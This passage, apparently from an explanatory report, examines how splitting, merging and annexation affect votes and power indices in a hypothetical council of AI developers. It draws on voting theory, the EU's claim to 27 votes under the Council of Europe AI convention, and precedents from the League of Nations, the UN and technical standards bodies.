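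If A and C have equal claims and, in separate cases, each faces B, which holds all the rest, then B receives the same amount in both cases. A and C must therefore receive equal awards, so a single function $f$ turns everyone's claims into awards. Merging two claimants shows that $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$, and proportionality follows as before.

### Rules that resist only one tactic

Founders who fear splitting but do not mind mergers have other options, as two old rules for dividing assets show. Under equal awards, all claimants receive the same amount, except that nobody receives more than their claim. Under equal losses, all claimants fall short of their claims by the same amount, except that nobody receives less than zero. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, report that equal awards always deter merging and equal losses always deter splitting.

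Suppose the four developers claim one vote per unit of capacity but the council has only 60 votes to distribute.

| Situation | Equal awards | Equal losses | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's votes as one member | 16.7 | 30 | 24 |
| A's votes as four members of size 10 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 24 |
| Votes of C and D as separate members | 26.7 | 10 | 18 |
| Votes of C and D after merging | 20 | 16.7 | 18 |

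Under the equal-losses rule, A would have a strong reason to stay whole, but D would get no votes and would gain by merging with C. In an AI council, this could encourage the industry to concentrate in fewer companies. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion for a wider family of rules, connecting resistance to merging with the inequality in step 2 above and resistance to splitting with the one in step 1.

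Giving members votes in proportion to their size does not stop them from exaggerating it. Zumer and colleagues studied claimants who must pay to support both the true and the false parts of their claims. Proportional division guaranteed honest claims only if proving a true claim cost nothing and supporting each dollar of false claim cost at least a dollar. Votes are not money, so these figures do not carry over directly to an AI council. But a body that based votes on computing capacity would need to make honest reports easy to verify and penalize false ones heavily.

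### Rounding to whole seats

Even a proportional rule can reward splitting or merging if a body has to round votes to whole numbers. This matters most when a council has only a few seats and each seat carries one vote.

One family of methods divides every member's size by the same number, rounds the results, and adjusts the divisor until the seats add up to the right total. Jefferson's method, which many parliaments use under the name d'Hondt, rounds down, Adams's method rounds up, and Webster's method rounds to the nearest whole number.

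Rounding down favours mergers. Two separate members each lose a fraction of a seat, but if they merge they lose only one fraction, and their original fractions may add up to a whole seat. Rounding up favours splits because each new member has its own fraction rounded up. Dividing six seats among the four developers can show both effects.

| Method and situation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
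| Jefferson, four separate members | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Jefferson, after C and D merge | 2 | 2 | 2 together | – |
| Adams, four separate members | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adams, after C splits into two members of size 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 together | 1 |

With Jefferson's method, a divisor of 12 gives A, B, C and D results of 3.33, 2.5, 1.67 and 0.83, which round down to six seats in total. If C and D merge, their combined result is 2.5 and the total rises to seven, so the divisor has to increase to bring it back to six. At 14, A drops to two seats and the merged member keeps two, one more than C and D had separately. With Adams's method, C gains a seat by splitting and B loses one.

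Balinski and Young (1977) showed in *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems* that, among methods that use a common divisor, Jefferson's is the only one that never penalises a merger and always gives members at least their exact share rounded down. Adams's is the only one that never penalises a split and never gives members more than their exact share rounded up. Under Jefferson's, Adams's or Webster's method, a merger of two members changes their combined total by at most one seat.

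*The Census and the Second Law* (2017) describes Jefferson's method as the only divisor method immune to strategic splitting, but this is true only under Balinski and Young's condition about exact shares. Balinski and Young discuss another divisor method that rewards mergers even more strongly than Jefferson's, but it leaves small parties with far fewer seats than they deserve.

The average effect of rounding is small. Janson (2011), in *Asymptotic bias of some election methods*, calculated it across many possible numbers of seats, for members whose sizes are not in simple ratios. If two members have a combined share $p$ of the total size, merging gains them an average of $(1-p)/2$ seats under Jefferson's method and loses them the same amount under Adams's. For example, two members with a combined share of 30% would gain an average of 0.35 seats by merging under Jefferson's method. Under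 Webster's method the average effect is zero, although a particular merger can still gain or lose a seat.

Janson's formulas imply that, under Adams's method, an actor with share $p$ of the total size gains an average of $(k-1)(1-p)/2$ seats by dividing into $k$ members, so each additional member adds to the gain. An actor with 40% of the total size would gain an average of about 0.9 seats by dividing into four members, which is a lot on a council with six seats but hardly noticeable in a body with 1,000 votes.

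No rounding method can completely resist both tactics. Ju and colleagues note that their theorem becomes an impossibility result when awards must be whole numbers. For example, if six votes were available and the developers split into ten equal members, each would deserve six-tenths of a vote. The simplest remedy is to allow fractional votes or to issue so many votes that rounding rarely matters. A body that gives each seat one vote can do this only by creating more seats.

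## Can dividing bring more power when the number of votes stays the same?

When votes are proportional, an actor can't gain votes by splitting, but splitting can still change its power index, because two members with 20 votes each tip decisions in different situations than one member with 40. Computer scientists call an attempt to gain power this way false-name manipulation.

### Splits in the four-developer council

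Suppose A divides its 40 votes equally between two subsidiaries and the quota stays at 51. The council now has five members, who can line up in 120 orders. Each subsidiary is pivotal in 22 of them, so A's combined Shapley-Shubik index is 44/120, or 11/30, down 5 percentage points from the 5/12 it had as a single member. With 40 votes, A could form a majority with either B or C alone, but a subsidiary with 20 votes needs at least two partners.

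The table gives each developer's total Shapley-Shubik index after different splits.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody splits | 41.7% | 25% | 25% | 8.3% |
| A splits into 20 and 20 | 36.7% | 35% | 18.3% | 10% |
| B splits into 20 and 10 | 50% | 25% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| B splits into 15 and 15 | 55% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 5% |

B's index stays the same if it splits into 20 and 10, but rises slightly if it splits into 15 and 15, because each half can then form a majority with A. Splitting into three members with 10 votes each would return its index to 25%. Even the 15-15 split helps A, B's largest rival, far more than it helps B.

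An actor that splits without calculating first will probably lose power. There are 50 ways for one of the four developers to divide its votes into two whole numbers. Of these, 44 lower its index, one leaves it unchanged and five raise it. All five split B into two parts of at least 11 votes each.

Under unanimity, every split raises the splitting developer's combined index. All members are equally powerful when everyone must agree, so A's index is 1/4 as one member, 2/5 as two and $k/(k+3)$ as $k$. The other developers have the same incentive to split, and Aziz and colleagues point out that splitting by everyone restores parity. If all four split in two, each has two of the eight members and its index returns to 1/4.

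### How much a split can change an index

Aziz and colleagues worked out the limits for an actor that splits in two. If the body has $n$ members before the split, the actor's Shapley-Shubik index is $\varphi$, and its two parts have indices $\varphi'$ and $\varphi''$, then

$$\frac{2}{n+1}\,\varphi\;\le\;\varphi'+\varphi''\;\le\;\frac{2n}{n+1}\,\varphi$$

The index can therefore never quite double, but in a large body it can fall almost to nothing.

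A council of four equal developers with 25 votes each can reach both limits. At a quota of 100, a developer that splits into 13 and 12 votes raises its power index from 25% to 40%, the largest possible gain for four members. At a quota of 85, the same split reduces its index from 25% to 10%, the largest possible loss. At this quota, all four developers had to agree before the split, but afterwards the other three have 75 votes and need only one of the two parts.

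For the Banzhaf index, the upper limit comes from counting the coalitions in which each part is critical. Take any group of other members that the undivided actor could have turned into a winning coalition, and compare the votes it lacks with the votes of the two parts:

- If either part has enough votes, each part is critical when the other stays out.
- If only the larger part has enough, it is critical whether or not the smaller part joins.
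- If neither has enough alone, each is critical once the other has joined.

There are two critical cases each time, so the actor's count exactly doubles. The other members' counts never fall, so the actor's share of all critical cases, its Banzhaf index, can at most double.

Large bodies can come close to this limit. Suppose one member has 2 votes, 99 members have 1 vote each, and 99 of the 101 votes are needed. If the larger member splits into two members with 1 vote each, their combined Banzhaf index is 1.98%, up from 1.04% before the split.

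The lower limit is less certain. Aziz and colleagues proved that the index cannot fall below $1/n$ of its original value, but did not find a body where it falls that far. In their worst example, a member that decides everything alone splits in half. Suppose a body of 20 has a quota of 30, one member with 40 votes and 19 members with 1 vote each. If the large member splits into two members with 20 votes each, their combined Banzhaf index is about 36%, down from 100% before the split.

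The two indices can also move in opposite directions. In the body with one 2-vote member, four 1-vote members and a quota of 5, splitting the larger member produces six equal members. Its two halves together then have 1/3 of the power on both indices, down from 40% on Shapley and Shubik's but up from 29% on Banzhaf's.

### When every large member can split

*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) examines what happens when several members split at once, into as many parts as they like. It calls a member small if it has one vote, and so cannot split, and large if it has more.

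The large members' combined power, measured by the Shapley-Shubik index, can be at most twice their combined share of the votes. A body with one 50-vote member, 49 single-vote members and a quota of 50 comes close to this limit, since the large member has all the power with just over half of the votes.

There is no similar limit in the other direction. If a 50-vote member and 50 single-vote members decide by unanimity, the large member has half of the votes but only 1/51 of the power. If it divided into 50 single-vote members, they would together have 50/100 of the power, more than 25 times as much.

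A member's Banzhaf index can exceed its vote share by an arbitrarily large factor. Gafni and colleagues give an example with one member that has 3,200 votes, 64,000 members with one vote each, and a quota of half the total. The large member has less than 5% of the votes but nearly all the power. If the small members vote by coin toss, the number of yes votes among them will almost always be within a few hundred of 32,000, so the large member's 3,200 votes decide the result. If the large member divided into single-vote members, their combined index would only equal its original vote share.

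They then described a game in which each large member chooses how to divide its votes and receives the total Shapley-Shubik index of its parts. However they divide their votes, the large members' combined index cannot exceed twice their combined share of the votes. This limit helps small members only if the large ones hold less than half of the votes. In the four-developer council, A, B and C hold 90% of the votes, so the limit is 180%, which gives D no protection.

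Gafni and colleagues also conjectured that no combination of splits can reduce the large members' combined Shapley-Shubik index by more than half. They tested this on every body in which the small members had fewer than 25 votes in total and the large members did too, which came to 5.8 million bodies and about 1.2 billion splits. The worst split divided the large members' combined power by 1.958, just under the conjectured limit of 2, and the best multiplied it by 12.5. Most splits changed it very little. The search settles the question for bodies of this size, but larger ones could still violate the conjecture.

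A large member that divides can lose much more than half of its power, because another member may gain what it loses. Suppose two members have 10 votes each and the quota is 11, so each has half of the power. If one divides into ten single-vote members, their combined share is only 1/11, and the other member's share rises to 10/11.

### Merging and annexation

Merging reverses a split, so it can also raise or lower a combined index. If B and C merged in the four-developer council, their combined Shapley-Shubik index would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because A and D would be one vote short of a majority without them. If C and D merged, their total would stay at 1/3. Under unanimity, a merger always reduces the partners' total, because several members with equal power become one.

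In simulations, Lasisi (2013, *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*) found that fewer mergers increased the merging members' combined power when the quota was a larger share of the votes. A high quota therefore tends to discourage merging, and under unanimity, splitting always increases a member's power.

In an annexation, one member takes over another's votes, as when a company buys a rival. This is profitable if the annexing member's power index rises, regardless of the index the other member had. Annexation is therefore profitable more often than merging, as Lasisi's simulations confirmed. It never lowers the annexing member's Shapley-Shubik index.

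Annexing another member can lower a member's own Banzhaf index, however. Aziz and colleagues give an example with a quota of 11, where one member has 6 votes, another has 5 and five have 1 each. If the largest member annexes one of the smallest, its votes rise to 7 but its index falls from 47.8% to 47.2%.

Annexing a larger member can also bring less power than annexing a smaller one. Suppose six members have 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and the quota is 9. If one of the 3-vote members annexes the other, its Banzhaf index becomes 40%. If it annexes the 2-vote member instead, its index becomes 41.2%.

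A buyer's Banzhaf index can fall even when its influence rises. In the first example, the largest member's chance of deciding a vote rises from 33/64 to 34/64. Felsenthal and Machover explain that the index falls in such cases because annexation also makes other members more influential. Here, each remaining 1-vote member's chance doubles from 1/64 to 1/32, so the buyer has a smaller share of a larger total.

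### How hard it is to find a profitable split

Aziz and colleagues proved that finding out whether an actor has any profitable split is NP-hard for both indices. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

The proof shows that anyone who could always recognise a profitable split could also solve the famous puzzle of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, the corresponding voting body has five members. Three have 8, 16 and 24 votes, which are the listed numbers multiplied by 8, and the other two have 1 and 2 votes. The quota is 27, which is 3 more than half of the three large members' combined votes.

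The 2-vote member matters only if some group of large members has exactly 24 votes. Such a group exists because 1 + 2 = 3. Splitting into two single votes then raises the member's Shapley-Shubik index from 1/12 to 1/10 and its Banzhaf index from 1/12 to 2/23. If the list were 1, 2, 4, with the quota set by the same rule, the member would be powerless whether or not it split. The puzzle therefore has the same answer as the question about splitting.

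Rey and Rothe (2018) determined the difficulty more exactly in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*. Even for a given split, checking whether it increases the member's power can require comparing two enormous numbers of coalitions. Such problems belong to a class called PP, short for probabilistic polynomial time. Solving a typical PP problem means determining whether more than half of all cases meet a condition, rather than whether at least one does, as in a typical NP problem.

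Rey and Rothe proved that, for the Shapley-Shubik index, deciding whether an actor can gain power by splitting into any fixed number of parts is PP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the complexity class PP. They proved the same for Penrose's measure, the chance of deciding a vote, when an actor splits into three or more parts. With two parts the question is trivial, because the parts' chances always add up to the original chance. Deciding whether a merger increases the actors' combined power is also PP-complete for both measures.

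If the number of parts is not fixed in advance, the problem is at least as hard as PP and might be harder. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* noted in 2024 that the problem's exact complexity was still unknown.

These hardness results give a real council little protection, because they describe how the work grows in the worst cases as bodies get larger, and an AI council would probably be small. If A splits in two, there are only 32 coalitions to check and 20 ways to divide its 40 votes into two whole numbers. A computer can try them all almost instantly.

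The calculation is also manageable for larger bodies if members have moderate numbers of votes. A program can add members one at a time and record how many coalitions have each size and each total number of votes. If the body has 100 votes, there are only 101 possible totals, from 0 to 100, regardless of the number of coalitions. Aziz and colleagues used this method to find the best split into a limited number of parts.

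When an exact calculation would take too long, an estimate is often good enough. With the sampling method that Aziz and colleagues used, about six million random samples give an index to within 0.1 percentage points, with one chance in 100,000 of a larger error. Under unanimity, an actor needs no calculation because splitting always raises its index.

### How often splitting raises the index

Aziz and colleagues tested how easy it is in practice to find a split that increases a member's power. They generated random bodies of 5 to 24 members with about 200 votes each, picked a quota at random between zero and the total, and tried every way to split a member's votes into two whole numbers.

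| Result | Shapley-Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies with at least one profitable split | More than 95.5% | More than 92.5% |
| Profitable splits as a share of all splits tried | Less than 40% | Less than 45% |

A member that tried every split would therefore nearly always find one that increased its power, but a member that picked a split at random would probably lose power.

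These figures are weak evidence of how often splitting would work in real institutions. About half of the random quotas were below a simple majority, which real bodies usually avoid, and the members were more similar in size than the world's AI powers. Aziz and colleagues also counted any gain of more than 0.2 percentage points as profitable. In the four-developer council, A, C and D have no profitable split in two, and B can gain only 1.7 points.

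### What a higher index is worth

An actor's index can rise without giving it more control over decisions. Under unanimity, A's index rises from 1/4 to 2/5 when A splits in two, but A could already block any proposal alone, so the second subsidiary adds no blocking power. A's chance of deciding a vote therefore stays at 1/8.

The same is true at any quota if A's parts always vote together. They cast the same 40 votes as A would have, so the same proposals pass. The large member whose Banzhaf index fell from 100% to 36% also keeps complete control if it directs both halves. With proportional votes, splitting therefore gives an actor no extra influence over a safety test or a pause in development.

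The indices change because they treat the parts as independent members. In *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) distinguish a voting rule from how people vote under it, and criticise research on blocs for presenting a change in behaviour as a change in the rule. A's split could lead to the opposite mistake, because the list of members changes but A still casts its votes in the same way. If the calculation accounts for the parts' common owner, A still has a 5/8 chance of deciding a vote at a quota of 51.

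Adding up the chances that each of A's parts decides a vote is misleading, as it was for the states in the 1958 Council. If A divides into four members with 10 votes each, and all seven members vote independently, each of the four has an 11/64 chance of deciding a vote. These chances add up to 44/64, more than A's original 40/64, but A has gained nothing. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the sum has no clear meaning because several members can be decisive in the same vote.

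Gafni and colleagues say that splitting may not change a party's influence, since its parts still vote together, but can change how much money or how many favours it obtains. If the four developers decided by unanimity and shared a $100 million research fund according to their Shapley-Shubik indices, A would receive $25 million as one member and $40 million as two. If they shared the fund according to votes, A would receive $40 million either way.

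Few charters divide money by a power index, so the index usually serves to predict how members would bargain. That prediction depends on whether the other members treat A's subsidiaries as separate. If B knows that A owns both, B has no reason to pay twice for the same consent. The losses from splitting are equally doubtful. When one of four equal developers splits at a quota of 85, its index falls because the others need only one of its two parts and could make them compete. An owner that controlled both parts could refuse to let them.

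An actor can still benefit from extra seats when the rules give each member a separate opportunity, even if everyone knows who owns the seats. Suppose the developers must agree unanimously on how to divide a fund, a randomly chosen member makes each proposal, and the delay after each failed proposal makes the fund worth slightly less to all of them. Each member can then expect a share equal to its chance of being chosen to propose. If A goes from one of four seats to two of five, its expected share rises from 1/4 to 2/5, although it has no more votes and no stronger veto than before.

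## Have states and companies multiplied their representation in practice?

States have controlled extra seats in international organisations since the nineteenth century, and some companies now hold several seats each in the groups that write technical standards. The first dispute over this kind of representation in AI concerns the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the European Union (EU) wants to join as a single member with 27 votes, one for each of its member states.

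### The status of the AI convention

The convention requires its parties to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and had 21 signatories two years later, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed no other ratification and no date of entry into force.

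Some websites wrongly report that the convention is in force or soon will be. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) claims that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified it and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France does not appear in the Dutch register.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces the text of the convention, which needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a state. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, so if the EU joins alone, as planned, only 19 states could supply the three ratifications. Fifteen of them have signed. If the last necessary ratification arrived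 in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article based on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new domestic law, and governments may be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would monitor the convention and recommend how to interpret it.

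The Conference must adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) has the words "by consensus" in square brackets because negotiators had not yet agreed on them. The convention doesn't say how many votes each party will have, and nobody can adopt the voting rules until the Conference exists. Until then, a committee of the Council of Europe looks after the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)*.

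### What 27 votes would be worth

EU governments decided in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that only the Union should join, because the convention largely overlaps with the EU's own AI Act. The European Commission would cast the Union's votes and should aim to obtain 27 of them. If it fails, it should propose that the member states be allowed to join alongside the Union.

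The EU therefore prefers to be one member with 27 votes, and its fallback is to appear as many separate members. The table shows the effect of each arrangement if all 20 other signatories join with one vote each.

| Arrangement | Votes controlled by the EU and its states | Total votes | Other votes needed for a simple majority | Other votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU joins alone with one vote | 1 | 21 | 10 | 13 |
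| EU joins alone with 27 votes | 27 | 47 | 0 | 5 |
| Member states also join, but the EU has no vote of its own | 27 | 47 | 0 | 5 |
| Member states also join, and the EU has its own vote | 28 | 48 | 0 | 4 |

With 27 votes, the Union would have 57% of the total and could alone pass anything that needed a simple majority. If decisions needed two-thirds, it could block any decision but would need five partners to pass one. Under the two-thirds rule and the coin-toss assumption, the Union would decide the outcome 99.4% of the time and each other party about 0.4% of the time. If every party, including the Union, had one vote, each would decide about 7.4% of the time.

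The EU's position would be even stronger at the start. If the convention took effect with the minimum of five parties, the EU would have 27 of 31 votes. It would hold at least two-thirds of the votes on its own until 14 other parties had joined, and a simple majority until 27 had.

On some questions the number of votes makes no difference. Amendments need the approval of the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, and then acceptance by every party, so the EU could block an amendment even with a single vote. Inviting a state that did not help negotiate the convention to join it also requires every party's consent. The 27 votes would matter most for recommendations on what the convention means. If the member states joined as well, each would gain its own veto over amendments, which would make the convention harder to change.

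### The case for and against the claim

The EU's best argument is that 27 states are giving up seats they could have had. With one vote, the Union would have no more say than San Marino or Andorra, although its membership would bind 27 countries with about 450 million people. States would have a reason not to pool their powers if they lost nearly all their votes by doing so. During a dispute over another Council of Europe treaty, the Commission argued in an explanatory text, published by the Council of the European Union, that the Union should have as many votes as the member states it binds.

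The best argument against the claim is that the EU would cast all 27 votes for one position. EU governments usually settle such positions by double majority, which 15 of the 27 states can meet if they are populous enough. Fifteen of the Conference's 47 governments could thus control a majority of its votes. Other federations, such as the United States and Switzerland, would have only one vote each, even though their states and cantons have considerable powers of their own.

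Other parties also have a practical reason to worry about recommendations on how to interpret the convention. The EU will implement the convention only through the AI Act and other EU law, so it would have an interest in interpreting the convention to require no more than EU law already does. With a simple majority, it could adopt that interpretation without anyone else's support.

These arguments support giving the EU more than one vote, but not letting it decide alone. A rule could give the EU 27 votes and also require some support from other parties. Those parties have the leverage to ask for this, because the Conference must adopt its rules by consensus and the convention cannot take effect until at least four of them ratify. But a state that wants a say must ratify early, because one that joins after the rules are adopted will have missed the chance to block the 27 votes.

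The fallback gives the EU leverage too, since a refusal could leave the other parties facing 27 or 28 separate members. But the EU might not carry it out. The instruction to the Commission is in the decision's preamble, and when governments approved the signing in 2024, the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action". In statements attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024), Portugal called the 27 votes extremely important. France insisted on the fallback and said it would consider its next steps if the Union obtained neither the votes nor the fallback. Twenty-four governments voted for signing and three abstained.

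### A similar dispute over the Istanbul Convention

The closest precedent is the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women. The EU joined in 2023, when many of its member states were already parties. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2024), the convention had 39 parties: the EU, 22 of its member states and 16 other states. Each party had one vote in the committee that oversees the treaty.

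The committee's secretariat proposed two changes. On any question, either the Union or its member states would vote, but not both. A decision would also need two-thirds of all votes cast and more than half of the votes cast by states outside the EU. The second requirement was meant to counterbalance the EU's majority. If everyone voted, the EU would need only four votes beyond its own 22 to reach two-thirds of the 38, but at least nine of the 16 other states would have to agree.

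The EU accepted the first change but proposed that the second, the extra majority, apply only when the EU had at least two-thirds of all the votes. It had 22 of 38, or 58%, so the extra majority would not have applied to ordinary decisions. In the AI convention's Conference, the same condition would protect the other parties only while there were 13 or fewer of them. Once a fourteenth joined, the EU would need only one outside vote to reach two-thirds.

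After the parties failed to agree in May 2024, the committee's chair proposed keeping the existing rules, which gave the Union one vote in addition to those of its member states. The proposal also included a commitment to seek consensus and a review within three years, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)67* (2025). It would take effect unless a party objected by 30 April 2025. Two days before the deadline, EU governments voted not to object, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

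Under that compromise, the EU and its member states have 23 of 39 votes and need three more for a two-thirds majority. Both sides of the AI dispute can use the precedent. The EU accepted a single vote for itself, but only because 22 of its members already had their own. No member state has joined the AI convention, so a rule of one vote per party would leave the whole Union with one vote there.

### The World Trade Organization's rule

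The EU has a better precedent in the World Trade Organization (WTO), where both the Union and its member states are members. Under the WTO's *Article IX Decision-Making*, the Union has as many votes as it has member states in the WTO. A footnote caps the combined votes of the Union and its members at that number, so the Union's own membership doesn't add a vote.

The EU's 27 votes would carry much more weight in the AI convention's Conference than they do in the WTO. The WTO has 166 members, but the EU has no extra vote of its own, so there are 165 possible votes. The EU has about 16% of them and can easily lose a vote, whereas it would have 57% in the Conference. The WTO also tries to decide by consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects, and it almost never votes. Its rule is good evidence that states will accept a union voting on behalf of its members, but weaker evidence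 that they should accept one with a permanent majority.

### Colonies in the telegraph and postal unions

European governments began to hold extra votes through their colonies soon after they created the first permanent international organisations. British India joined the International Telegraph Union in 1868, three years before Britain, whose own telegraphs were still in private hands. The Universal Postal Union's 1878 convention treated British India and Canada as separate countries. It also grouped the Danish, French, Dutch, Portuguese and Spanish colonies into one country per colonial power. Britain therefore had three votes, while Germany, which had no colonies yet, had one.

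There was an administrative reason for this. India and Canada ran their own postal services, and India's telegraph lines carried a large share of the traffic between Europe and Asia. But the votes also had political value, and governments without them wanted the same advantage.

The 1906 Berlin convention on radiotelegraphy limited each government to six votes, including those of its colonies. By the 1912 London convention, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and the United States had six votes each. The United States had separate votes for Alaska, Hawaii, the Philippines, Puerto Rico and the Panama Canal Zone. Russia had separate votes for eastern and western Siberia, which suggests that governments had begun listing territories to reach the limit.

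Once all five powers had six votes each, none had gained an advantage over the others. Countries with no territories to list lost influence, because the five together now had 30 votes instead of five. A cap on each actor's votes kept the powers from adding more, but those able to reach it still benefited.

Extra colonial votes lasted until 1973 in the telegraph union's successor, the International Telecommunication Union, which kept separate memberships for groups of overseas territories. The Universal Postal Union still has one membership for Britain's overseas territories and another for Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten, which belong to the Kingdom of the Netherlands.

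### Six votes for the British Empire

The British Empire had six of the 42 founding seats in the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations (UN). They belonged to Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India. American opponents of the League argued that Britain could outvote the United States six to one.

The documented reason for these seats was instead that Canada's prime minister, Robert Borden, and other leaders of the self-governing dominions wanted their countries recognized as separate nations after their losses in the First World War. India's case for separate recognition was weaker, because it was still under British rule and London controlled its foreign policy.

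President Woodrow Wilson replied that the six votes would seldom matter. Most decisions of the League's Assembly needed unanimity, so one vote could block a proposal as well as six could. Britain also had only one seat on the smaller Council. The objection was stronger for elections, admissions and some reports on disputes, which did not need unanimity in the Assembly.

In October 1919, the US Senate narrowly rejected an amendment that would have given the United States as many votes in the League of Nations as the British Empire. It later attached a reservation to the treaty saying that the United States would not be bound by decisions in which a member and its dominions or colonies had together cast more than one vote. The Senate never approved the treaty, so the United States stayed out of the League. The British Empire's six votes contributed to the opposition, but many senators cared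 more about the commitment to defend other members against attack. Extra seats can therefore discourage a rival from joining even when they add little voting power.

### Three seats for the Soviet Union

The Soviet attempt to gain seats is much better documented. In 1944 the Soviet Union changed its constitution to let its republics conduct foreign relations. A few months later, at the Dumbarton Oaks conference on the future UN, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko asked for all 16 republics to become founding members. Soviet leaders feared that Britain would vote with its dominions, and the United States with Latin American countries.

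The Allied leaders compromised at Yalta in February 1945, and Ukraine and Byelorussia (now Belarus) received United Nations seats alongside the Soviet Union. Franklin Roosevelt got Britain and the Soviet Union to promise to support extra votes for the United States if it asked for them, but the US government dropped the idea after the press revealed the agreement.

The Soviet Union controlled three of the 51 founding seats in the UN General Assembly, or 5.9%. Under the coin-toss assumption, three votes cast together would decide a simple-majority vote about 33% of the time, compared with 11% for a country with one vote. These figures overstate the practical value of the seats, because the Soviet Union often faced majorities too large for three votes to overturn. The seats did not affect its veto in the Security Council, where it had one permanent seat.

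An actor can also lose control of the seats it creates. Canada and other dominions increasingly made their own foreign policies between the world wars, and Ukraine and Belarus kept their UN seats when they became independent in 1991. When the General Assembly voted 141 to 5 in March 2022 to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Ukraine voted for the resolution and Belarus joined Russia in voting against it. Companies face less of this risk because a parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's managers.

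### Affiliates in mobile phone standards

A corporate group can openly obtain several votes in 3GPP, the partnership of regional standards organisations that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, including 5G. A company takes part by joining one of those organisations, and each individual member has one vote. A group's affiliates can join separately, sometimes through different regional organisations. Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm have all been listed as members under more than one legal entity.

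Technical proposals need 71% of the votes cast if members cannot reach consensus. If 60 unrelated companies vote, a proposal needs 43 votes, so 18 opponents can block it. If two of those companies each cast eight votes through affiliates instead of one, the total rises to 74 and blocking requires 22. The two corporate groups already have 16 of those 22 votes, so they need six allies instead of 16.

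A company with several affiliates in 3GPP is not necessarily seeking extra votes. A multinational may have research teams in Sweden, China and the United States, each with reasons to join the local standards body. 3GPP settles most technical questions by consensus, although votes matter in contested leadership elections. Nobody appears to have measured how often affiliates' votes have changed 3GPP's decisions.

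The European Commission has nevertheless complained about the practice in the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, one of 3GPP's partner organisations. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, it objected that some multinationals had acquired more votes there than the bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. This is evidence that votes were unequal, but not that the multinationals used theirs to force through a particular standard.

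### The suspension of IEEE 802.20

The voters in the standards groups of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) are usually individual engineers, who earn the right to vote by attending meetings and are supposed to use their own professional judgement. A company can therefore gain influence by sending more employees or paying consultants to attend, without creating subsidiaries.

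This became a serious problem in IEEE 802.20, a working group on mobile broadband in which some participants' ties to companies were unclear. Qualcomm and Kyocera supported the leading proposal. Intel and Motorola, which backed a competing technology from another IEEE group, complained about how the working group was run. In June 2006, IEEE's standards board suspended 802.20's work for several months, citing a lack of transparency, possible dominance and other irregularities.

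The board replaced the group's leaders, and in 2007 the group switched to voting by entity. Each company and its affiliates then shared one vote, however many engineers they sent. The group completed its standard in 2008, but the industry hardly used it.

IEEE considered the risk of dominance serious enough to suspend the work, but the suspension does not prove that one company had secretly bought a majority. The complainants also had their own commercial reasons to delay a rival technology. The group's later history provides little evidence on whether entity voting produces better standards, because mobile operators were already choosing other systems.

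### New voters before the Office Open XML decision

A company can also gain influence by encouraging others to join. In 2007, Microsoft wanted its document format, Office Open XML, to become an international standard through a fast-track procedure run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and another standards body. Each country had one vote, cast by its national standards organisation. Approval required yes votes from two-thirds of the participating members that voted yes or no, and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those of observer countries, could be negative.

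Shortly before the vote, about eleven countries upgraded to participating membership, including Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Lebanon, Malta and Pakistan. Most of the newcomers voted yes. Critics suspected that Microsoft had recruited them, while Microsoft said it was encouraging wider participation. IBM, which supported a competing format, was lobbying for a no vote.

The evidence from Sweden is firmer. More than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it decided how to vote. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with joining and voting, which it said was against its policy. The Swedish standards institute cancelled the result because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden did not cast a yes or no vote in the international ballot.

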